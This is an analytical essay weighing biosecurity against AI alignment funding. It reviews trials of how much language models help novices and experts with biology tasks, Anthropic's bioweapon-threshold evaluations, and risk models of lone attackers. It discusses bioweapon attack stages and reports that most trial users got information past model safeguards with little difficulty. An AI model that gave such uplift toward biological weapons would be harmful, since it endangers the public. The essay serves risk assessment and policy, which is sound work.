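# Does AI-enabled biological risk make biosecurity a better use of money than AI alignment?

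## The argument that AI progress makes biosecurity more valuable

Biosecurity aims to prevent dangerous disease outbreaks, including those caused by deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents, and to limit the damage from outbreaks that still occur. AI alignment is research and engineering meant to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The two fields share many donors, particularly within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. These donors long treated biological risk and AI risk as separate problems. Now that AI systems can answer expert questions in biology, some of these donors argue that AI progress is itself a reason to spend more on biosecurity.

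The argument matters most to people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of both fields, wrote in an April 2026 call for biosecurity proposals that AI could make it easier for people to obtain novel biological weapons. It planned to spend more, and faster, because the problem was growing more urgent.

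This argument depends heavily on how severe an outbreak has to be to count. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses "global catastrophic" loosely for risks that threaten great damage worldwide. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, is much worse and much less likely. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, cited a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years, but put the lifetime chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%. Donors who care mainly about future generations give nearly all their weight to the smaller number. It also matters a great deal to the comparison with alignment, because those donors fear that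 AI could destroy the whole future too.

### The argument in premises

The case for biosecurity runs as follows.

1. AI systems lower the barriers to a biological attack, so that more people could carry one out.
2. They do so before transformative AI arrives, and so before anyone has AI powerful enough to remove the danger.
3. Defences that people build now would work during that period.
4. Therefore, if transformative AI is only a few years away, biosecurity work is worth more today than it would be if AI progress were slow.

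Premise 1 concerns who can carry out an attack. An attack requires someone with the motive, the skill and the materials, and very few people have ever had all three. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* points out that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, killed five people. The essay nonetheless predicts a future in which a small group could kill everyone, because the knowledge, talent, motivation and money needed for an attack keep falling, which puts one within reach of more people.

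A decent objection is that spreading biological skills more widely might change little if attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use them.

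The good behaviour of trained biologists is fair evidence that few people are willing to attack, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a group that wanted to attack got expert help. Biologists are unrepresentative because they have spent years in study, have careers to lose, and work beside colleagues who might notice something. Other groups have wanted to attack but lacked the skill. Snyder-Beattie said that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons, and that terrorist organisations typically lack very talented scientists. He also stressed that an attacker with excellent instructions would still have to obtain physical materials, and that suppliers can run checks.

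Premise 2 is that AI will increase biological risk before it reduces it. A future AI system might design protection for everybody, but delivering it takes factories, supply chains and government consent, whereas a model that gives expert advice needs only a user. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues for the same order on the ground that faster science leads to dangerous knowledge sooner, even if AI systems refuse to help attackers. The premise would fail if defenders got capable systems well before attackers and used the lead well, which nobody can rule out.

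Premise 3 depends as much on when a defence becomes usable as on how good it is. A medical technology that needs fifteen years to mature cannot help against a danger that peaks in five. Snyder-Beattie favours simple equipment that governments can stockpile in bulk, such as reusable respirators with a shelf life of about 20 years, to keep society running while scientists develop treatments. He wants his programme in place in about two and a half years. Asked whether AI had set that deadline, he answered "possibly", and said he also chose it partly because he thought it was feasible. He thinks even a 10% chance that AI will speed up the creation of biological weapons would justify a sprint.

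Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could still be false, because short timelines bring the danger closer but may also end it sooner. If AI doubles the yearly risk and halves the number of years in which the risk exists, the total risk stays the same.

### The opposite lesson from short timelines

Many people who expect transformative AI soon conclude that work on anything else is nearly pointless. Some of them are optimists who expect aligned superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability and does what people want, and see little point in working on problems it will soon solve.

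One weakness of this reasoning is that much of the work of solving a problem comes after the invention. An AI system might design cheap cultivated meat, but companies would still have to build the plants, regulators would have to approve the product and customers would have to want it. A few years of ordinary progress in the meantime would also be valuable in themselves. The same reasoning could equally justify leaving alignment itself for AI to solve. It is especially weak for biosecurity because, unlike with malaria, attackers can use the same AI tools as the defenders, and a cure for an engineered pandemic may come after many people have already died.

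The the risk of misaligned AI would make gains in other areas worthless, as pessimists argue, only if AI were almost certain to kill everyone. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30%, work against pandemics keeps roughly 70% of the value it would otherwise have, because it still helps in futures without such a catastrophe. Even at 90%, it keeps about a tenth. Nuclear war would also wipe out the achievements of most charities, but hardly anyone thinks every charity should therefore work on preventing it.

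Others expect AI to bring upheaval, but neither rescue nor doom. They think today's plans will become obsolete, and they recommend saving money until AI's effects are clearer. But fields that lose their funding also lose experienced people, and may have nobody left to act on the better information when it comes. If the upheaval is truly unpredictable, it is as likely to help a given project as to harm it, and it is as much a reason to doubt today's alignment research as any other current work. The advice is even worse for biosecurity because, if premise 2 is right, the danger will come during the waiting period.

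All of these positions assume that the AI transition will be a single, narrow event that determines the value of the whole future. Bertrand Russell took a similar view of atomic weapons in 1951, when he wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, a shrunken population back in barbarism, or one government in control of all the major weapons. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter. This kind of forecast may still prove right for AI, but an uneven transition over ten or twenty years would leave a lot of room for other work to matter.

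### Undercut, outweighed or amplified

AI can undercut a project by making it less valuable. It can outweigh a project that is worth as much as before, because work on AI is worth more. It can also amplify a project by making it more valuable than it would be without AI. The argument for dropping everything else relies on undercutting, and the replies to it show at most that undercutting is partial.

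Controls on laboratory supplies illustrate amplification. As long as most would-be attackers don't know how to make a weapon, restricting materials adds only a little safety, because few people could use them to make one. If AI supplies the knowledge, materials become the main remaining barrier, and the same controls prevent far more attacks. The argument from the three premises generalises this example to biosecurity as a whole.

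A committed supporter of AI work can accept all of this and still favor AI work. They can hold that most other causes are about as valuable as before, but that AI is so important that work on it does more good. Showing that biosecurity remains valuable despite AI therefore does not show that it is more valuable than alignment. Supporters of this reply also tend to doubt amplification, because a project that looked unimpressive before considering AI will seldom look excellent afterwards. That seems right as a general presumption. Biosecurity is more likely than most causes to be an exception, since AI increases the danger it addresses, but the presumption is a good reason to ask how large the effect is.

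Whether a donor should switch from alignment to biosecurity depends on how much AI raises the value of biosecurity work and how far behind alignment it started. Suppose, for illustration, that a million dollars buys 100 units of good in alignment and 10 in biosecurity. If AI triples the value of biosecurity work, the same money buys 30 units there, and the donor should still give to alignment. Biosecurity would match alignment only if AI made it ten times as valuable. If biosecurity started at 50 units, doubling its value would be enough. A donor can therefore accept every premise of the argument, and its conclusion that AI has made biosecurity much more valuable, and still be right to fund alignment.

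### The value of the next dollar

The decision falls to a marginal funder, who chooses where the next sum of money goes and takes existing spending as given. The total good a field does is irrelevant to that choice. For example, mass childhood immunisation is among the best things anyone has ever paid for, but it is unlikely to be the best use of the next donation because governments and large foundations already fund it.

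80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* offers a standard way to estimate what the next dollar does. It splits the answer into importance (how much good would come of solving the problem), tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem gets now). Written as ratios, they multiply together so that the middle terms cancel:

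good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

80,000 Hours measures tractability by the share of a problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve. It assumes that returns usually diminish logarithmically, so each doubling achieves about as much as the one before. If the world spends $100 million a year on a problem, and doubling that would solve 10% of it, an extra $1 million would solve about 0.14%. If the world already spends $1 billion a year on an equally tractable problem, the same $1 million would solve about 0.014%, a tenth as much.

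*Against neglectedness* accepts parts of the framework but argues that it gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours itself warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. People may avoid a field because there is little useful to do in it.

One funder's budgets give a rough idea of how crowded the two fields are. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field, and $30 million to biosecurity. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports an expected 2026 total of over $1 billion for the AI portfolio, and more than $150 million for biosecurity so far that year. Both budgets have grown at least fivefold, so within this portfolio biosecurity is about as neglected, relative to AI safety, as it was two years earlier. Governments and AI companies also fund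 work on these problems, much of it for their own purposes, and their spending is harder to count.

Snyder-Beattie used this kind of reasoning to choose his field. He told 80,000 Hours that AI risk is at most about ten times as important as biological risk, and that biological risk can make up the difference by being more neglected and tractable. But he also compared a 1% to 3% chance of extinction from biological risk with a 30% chance from AI, which makes AI between ten and thirty times as important. In *Ajeya's quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra similarly weighs the larger risk from AI against a biological risk that is more neglected and tractable.

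To find the point at which a marginal funder should switch from alignment to biosecurity, one needs estimates of five quantities:

- the yearly hazard, h: the probability per year of an existential biological catastrophe without AI help;
- the risk multiplier, u: the factor by which AI help raises the yearly probability of a biological catastrophe;
- the danger window, W: the years between AI giving serious help to attackers and the point at which biological risk is removed or overtaken by other events;
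- the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI;
- the returns ratio, k: the proportional cut in biological risk from one extra dollar, divided by the proportional cut in AI risk from one extra dollar.

The product h × u × W approximates the existential biological risk during the window, as long as the probabilities are small and AI help raises the existential part of the risk as much as the rest. Biosecurity is the better use of the next dollar when that product, multiplied by k, exceeds the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Progress in AI affects the multiplier u most directly. Laboratory trials can measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet alone, but no trial measures u itself.

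## How much AI has been measured to help

A fair trial of uplift gives two groups the same task but lets only one use AI. Both groups have the internet, because a novice who succeeds with AI might have succeeded with online papers, textbooks and videos alone. Most trials ask people to answer questions or write plans at a computer. A few have had people handle living cells and chemicals in a wet lab, but nearly all of those were short or were small pilots.

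### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest wet-lab trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group any techniques. Participants got a goal for each of five tasks, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included some they did not need. The scientists who judged the results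 did not know which group each sample came from.

Three of the tasks together stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was a harmless one that cannot replicate on its own. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five with the internet alone (6.6%). Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, published the success rates task by task:

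| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

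Few people finished the core tasks, fewer than experts had forecast, so the headline comparison is weak evidence either way. The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% is one person. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After the trial, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74, a moderate hindrance, and 2.62. The estimate for completing the whole core sequence is 1.3. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but these results make it hard to believe that mid-2025 AI made the average novice ten times as capable in a laboratory.

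However, the average novice may not be the right person to worry about, because a group planning an attack needs only one talented member. Between 5% and 7% of participants completed all three core tasks. If success at one task had no connection with success at another, multiplying the rates in the table would give only 1% or 2%, so the successes clustered in a few people. Part of this clustering comes from the trial's design, since participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. The rest probably reflects talent or persistence. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped some kinds of people more than others, but they could check only the cell-growing task, and the sample was small for that purpose.

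The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had earlier run a similar but very small study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a wet lab, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, against one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. After the second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded and either two or three without. The paper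 gives a count of three, but also states that only one more person in that group succeeded, which would make two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of AI's effect.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed during it. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk, expecting beginners to prefer it. People found it distracting and used the written instructions instead. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

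### Novices at a computer

AI's advantage looks much larger when the whole task happens on a screen. The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions) on practical problems in virology experiments. Many questions include images, and a correct answer must identify every true statement in a list. Expert virologists average about 22%. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model scored 58%.

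These are the models' own scores. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with such models. They gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and working without it. The other 47, who had scientific training outside laboratory biology and could program, took coding and design tasks, and each worked either only with AI or only without it.

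Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Although the models had their ordinary safeguards in place, about 90% of the people using them gave no sign of difficulty in getting the information they wanted.

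AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, a long design exercise in virology, where novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Both groups had received the published paper the exercise was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task one of reading information rather than finding it. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret, but it fits the idea that AI helps novices largely by leading them to the right source.

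### Why the gains shrink at the bench

The two larger trials used models of about the same generation, so progress in AI can't explain the difference between their results. The difference also remains when both sets of results are expressed as odds ratios. Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio was 4.16, while the highest for any task in the Hong trial was about 1.8, for growing cells.

Part of the explanation is that an expert has already written each benchmark question in the right technical terms and included the facts that matter. A novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and unsuitable supplies for the DNA-assembly task. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

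Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or recognise healthy cells. Both groups in the Hong trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The people who used AI found it less useful by the end of the trial than they had in the second week, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

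Inexperience with AI may have contributed, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of working out what to do and a 10% chance of then doing it correctly by hand. The chance of success is 5%, and perfect instructions would raise it only to 10%. AI can raise the chance above 10% only by also improving the handwork, for example through better demonstrations, or by passing the work to a machine. Benchmarks test only whether someone can work out what to do, so the difficulty of the handwork doesn't limit their scores.

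### Trained biologists

If poor manual skill and judgement hold novices back, people who already have laboratory skills might benefit more from the same models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that scientists in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic skills.

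Much of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. In that trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic has since run more demanding trials with scientists and publishes the results in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safeguards.

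The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes two trials with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefence. In one, Anthropic gave them 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards averaged 4.3 of these errors and wrote significantly better protocols than six people with only the internet. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and a perfect one would still be hard to carry out.

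These groups are small, and the results look noisy. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer errors on average (5.6) than people with its successor, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days rather than three. Mythos Preview working alone with software tools averaged 4.0 errors, about the same as when a biologist was using it, so the biologists seem to have added little on this task.

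A single fatal error makes a protocol fail, but lowering the average number can still sharply raise the chance that a protocol has none. If fatal errors occurred at random, an average of 6.6 would leave about one protocol in 700 free of them, an average of 4.3 about one in 70, and an average of 1.8, the level that Anthropic had said it would treat as notable, about one in six. These figures are only an illustration, because errors in real protocols are not random and the best protocol in the Mythos Preview group still had two fatal ones. But they show how the chance of success can rise fast while no trial participant succeeds.

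In the other trial, ten biologists using Mythos Preview had up to 16 hours to devise a plan for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan both owed a lot to the model and was likely to succeed. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

Anthropic also has specialists work with each model and rate its help from 0, no better than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The median for Mythos Preview was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Several specialists said it helped most with subjects they knew least about, although one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. In September 2026 biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 as well. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

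One exercise for the Mythos 5.1 card comes closer to showing AI replacing expertise. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist outscored one of the teams with one. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view said the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise does not measure uplift. Five teams are also too few to show that specialists no longer matter.

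### More attackers or worse weapons

AI could let more people make weapons that experts can already make, or let experts make worse weapons than anyone can make today. Trials with novices provide evidence only about the first risk. A donor worried about human survival probably has more reason to fear the second.

Experts can also account for most of the risk from weapons that already exist. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 novices want to carry out an attack and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a working weapon, while ten experts each have a 1 in 100 chance. The experts are then about ten times as likely to produce one. If AI raises the novices' chances by 40%, which is about what the pooled estimate from the Hong trial suggests for a single task, the expected number of weapons rises by about 4%. The same improvement for the experts raises it by about 36%. Novices would matter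 much more if AI multiplied their chances by ten, which would raise the expected number by about 80%.

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

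Anthropic has never claimed to be certain that a model had crossed the CB-1 threshold. It introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because, as it later explained, it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training. It now treats its most capable models as though they had crossed the threshold, and applies real-time filters and access controls. These safeguards are a precaution, so they don't show how many more people could make a weapon.

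It has become harder for Anthropic to judge whether its models cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic was fairly comfortable that Mythos Preview fell short. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it again found that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

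Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic had given notice of a revision in the Mythos Preview card, where it argued that, read very literally, the old wording already applied to many models because they made people more productive. That complaint is reasonable, but under the new wording a model can make a skilled team considerably more dangerous without crossing CB-2, so "below CB-2" does not mean little uplift when estimating the risk from experts.

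Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the company that sells the models. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. These are slow and hard to repeat for every release, and a few graders' opinions can decide the outcome.

### Design models and coding agents

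Unlike chatbots, biological design models learn mainly from protein, DNA or RNA sequences rather than ordinary text. They predict how changing a sequence will alter what the molecule does, and some propose new sequences with a desired property. Such predictions are of little use to someone who can't run experiments. The models are therefore likely to expand what experts can make more than they increase the number of people who can make anything, though no published trial seems to have measured either effect.

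General-purpose AI has started to do some of the same work. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a challenge from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Participants use a small set of experimental measurements to make predictions about other RNA sequences and to design new sequences that work better. Dyno had already given the challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos Preview's average performance was in the top quarter of this group, and above the 90th percentile for prediction, but below the best person's. Anthropic calls this kind of skill necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences. A design must also work in a living organism, which only testing can establish.

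Coding agents could let people use design tools that they lack the programming skill to run themselves. These AI systems carry out many steps on their own, running software and checking the results. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and reports that leading models already match or exceed human experts. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices working on one of these tasks scored 78% with AI and 17% without it, the largest gap on any task.

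In the ABC-Bench study, an OpenAI model also wrote a procedure for joining pieces of DNA and successfully ran it on a liquid-handling robot. This matters because novices are limited by their lack of hands-on lab skill, which they may not need if a robot does the work. But this was a single demonstration of a routine task, and somebody had to supply the robot and the materials. If laboratory robots became cheap and easy to hire, the Hong trial would be a poor guide to what novices could do.

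### Misuse outside the trials

Trials recruit volunteers, so they don't measure how many people would use AI to try to do harm. Anthropic published some evidence on that in September 2026. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, it said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The company described the cases as notable and novel examples, not typical misuse, and said its latest models restrict such research more tightly.

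The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes further than the Associated Press, describing a 154-page report with case studies of scientific researchers who used the models "to develop biological weapons". The Associated Press wording is safer, because research that could have led to a weapon includes work that was years away from one, and perhaps work by people who never intended to make one.

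If the Examiner is right that the people involved were working scientists, the cases weaken the reassurance that biologists with the skill to attack rarely want to. The cases can't show how much AI helped, because nobody knows what these people would have achieved without it. They also don't show how common such cases are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and can see only what happens on its own systems.

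### The trials nobody has run

No published wet-lab trial appears to have used models from 2026 or tested trained biologists. All the lab measurements are therefore of beginners using AI that is more than a year old. The evidence on newer models and on experts comes entirely from written tasks.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Hong trial, gave some of the reasons in an article for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as leading biology benchmarks cost to build, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He would like such trials to happen about twice a year. Trials with experts would be harder still, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, original research has no agreed measure of success, and the work itself could be dangerous.

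Without them, any estimate of how much AI helps a capable attacker is close to a guess. The ratio of 1.4 might be too high for experts, who already succeed at many laboratory tasks and so have less room to improve. It might also be far too low, because experts can recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. The ratio for novices may also have grown. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would have clearer implications for policy. Since 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks with the internet alone, such a rise would make novices with AI a little more than three times as likely to complete them.

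## From AI help to the yearly chance of an epidemic

Someone trying to start an epidemic has to get through several stages and can fail at any of them. Researchers therefore estimate the yearly risk by multiplying the number of people who might attack by the share who could make a weapon, the share of those people who try in a given year, and the share of attempts that succeed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a shorter calculation of the same kind, which multiplies the chance that a dangerous AI capability exists by the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse does harm.

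AI can change several terms at once, and their effects multiply. If it doubles both the number of people who could make a weapon and the share who try, the risk quadruples. But experts and novices have very different abilities before AI helps them, so we should estimate the risk from each group separately and add the results. If experts account for most of the total, AI can increase the overall risk by a much smaller factor than it improves novices' performance in a laboratory trial.

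### A model of the lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through the steps from AI help to the yearly chance of an epidemic, but only for epidemics that one to five people start deliberately, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Aum Shinrikyo would be too large to count. An epidemic is defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. Because the model excludes states and larger groups and mainly covers known viruses, Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

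He starts with people who could afford the equipment, which he prices at $10,000 to $100,000. He divides them by education into those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and the rest.

The next term is the share of each group who could make a known virus in a well-equipped laboratory. Righetti had no direct measurements when he wrote, so he combined earlier expert estimates, a survey and error rates from other skilled work. He assumes that of the would-be attackers who try for a month, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. If the survey's median answers are right, those who continue for at least a year would still account for 63% of the expected successes among STEM graduates. To have a large effect, AI would therefore have to make success possible within three to six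 months, before most novices give up.

An attacker who can do the laboratory work must also obtain materials, set up somewhere to work, avoid detection and release the virus. Righetti estimates that, among people who can do the laboratory work, about two-thirds of PhDs and about a quarter of the others would manage this. They are unusually able or determined, so they should do better at these practical steps than the average member of their group.

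Very few people would attempt an attack. Righetti's central estimate is 0.3 attempts a year per million capable PhDs, and a tenth of that rate or less for everyone else. He gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. This is the rounded product of three guesses: a 40% chance that at least one known virus would work, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that does, and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely.

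Righetti's AI scenario has two conditions. A trial must find that the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI. AI must also help them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates satisfactory, or 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The table gives his central estimates before and after AI meets both conditions, assuming no new safeguards. The bottom row shows the product of the estimates above it.

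| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Could also manage the practical side | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

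The three groups' combined chance of an attack is about 0.8% a year without AI and 5.7% with it. If a fifth of attacks cause epidemics, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's own simulations, which vary every estimate, give 0.15% and 1.05%, a sevenfold increase.

Better laboratory skills among graduates produce less than half of that increase. Raising their success rate from 1% to 11%, with everything else unchanged, only triples the risk, because PhDs account for about three-quarters of the initial risk. Righetti also assumes that an AI this capable would double the PhDs' success rate and help people without STEM degrees. Together, these changes multiply the risk by a little over four. The rest comes from his assumption that twice as many novices would try once they knew that AI had improved their chances. This is plausible, but it is a guess about motives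 that a laboratory trial can't test.

AI's help with planning makes no visible difference to the figures in the table. Righetti reasons that the extra people who could make a virus with AI would be less exceptional than those who could make one without it, and so worse at the practical side, but that AI's planning help would roughly cancel this out. The estimate is shaky because his text argues for a practical success rate of 50% among capable novices, while his tables use 26% or 33%. Using 50% would raise the estimated increase in risk from sevenfold to tenfold.

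Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000. Righetti assumes, based largely on natural epidemics, that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people on average. Multiplying that by the 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice his 14,000. His figure is lower because he reports the median of his simulations, and rare, enormous epidemics raise the average far more than the median.

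In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths nearly quadruple to 52,000. This is mostly because Righetti raises the average death toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. A risk multiplier based on the number of epidemics would leave out most of this harm.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Among the experts alone, it rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. This is only weak confirmation, because the reviewers had already read Righetti's draft and his numbers may have anchored theirs.

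### What a larger group of forecasters expected

Righetti's model covers only lone attackers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) covers any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely such an epidemic was in 2028, and then how their answers would change if AI reached various capabilities by early 2026.

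The median expert gave a 0.3% chance, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities raised the median by similar amounts. For example, it was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular well-studied virus. The generalists gave similar answers.

The experts behind these medians disagreed widely. Their estimates of how likely a novice was to succeed in the laboratory differed by several orders of magnitude. Righetti reports that they also split on whether anyone knows of a virus that would cause an epidemic if released. Answers clustered near yes or near no, so a median between the two clusters may reflect hardly anyone's view.

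AI had already reached the capability that the median expert linked to a 1.5% risk. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virology team on the test, a result most participants had not expected until after 2030. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Judging by the Hong trial, AI from around the same time had not met the laboratory conditions.

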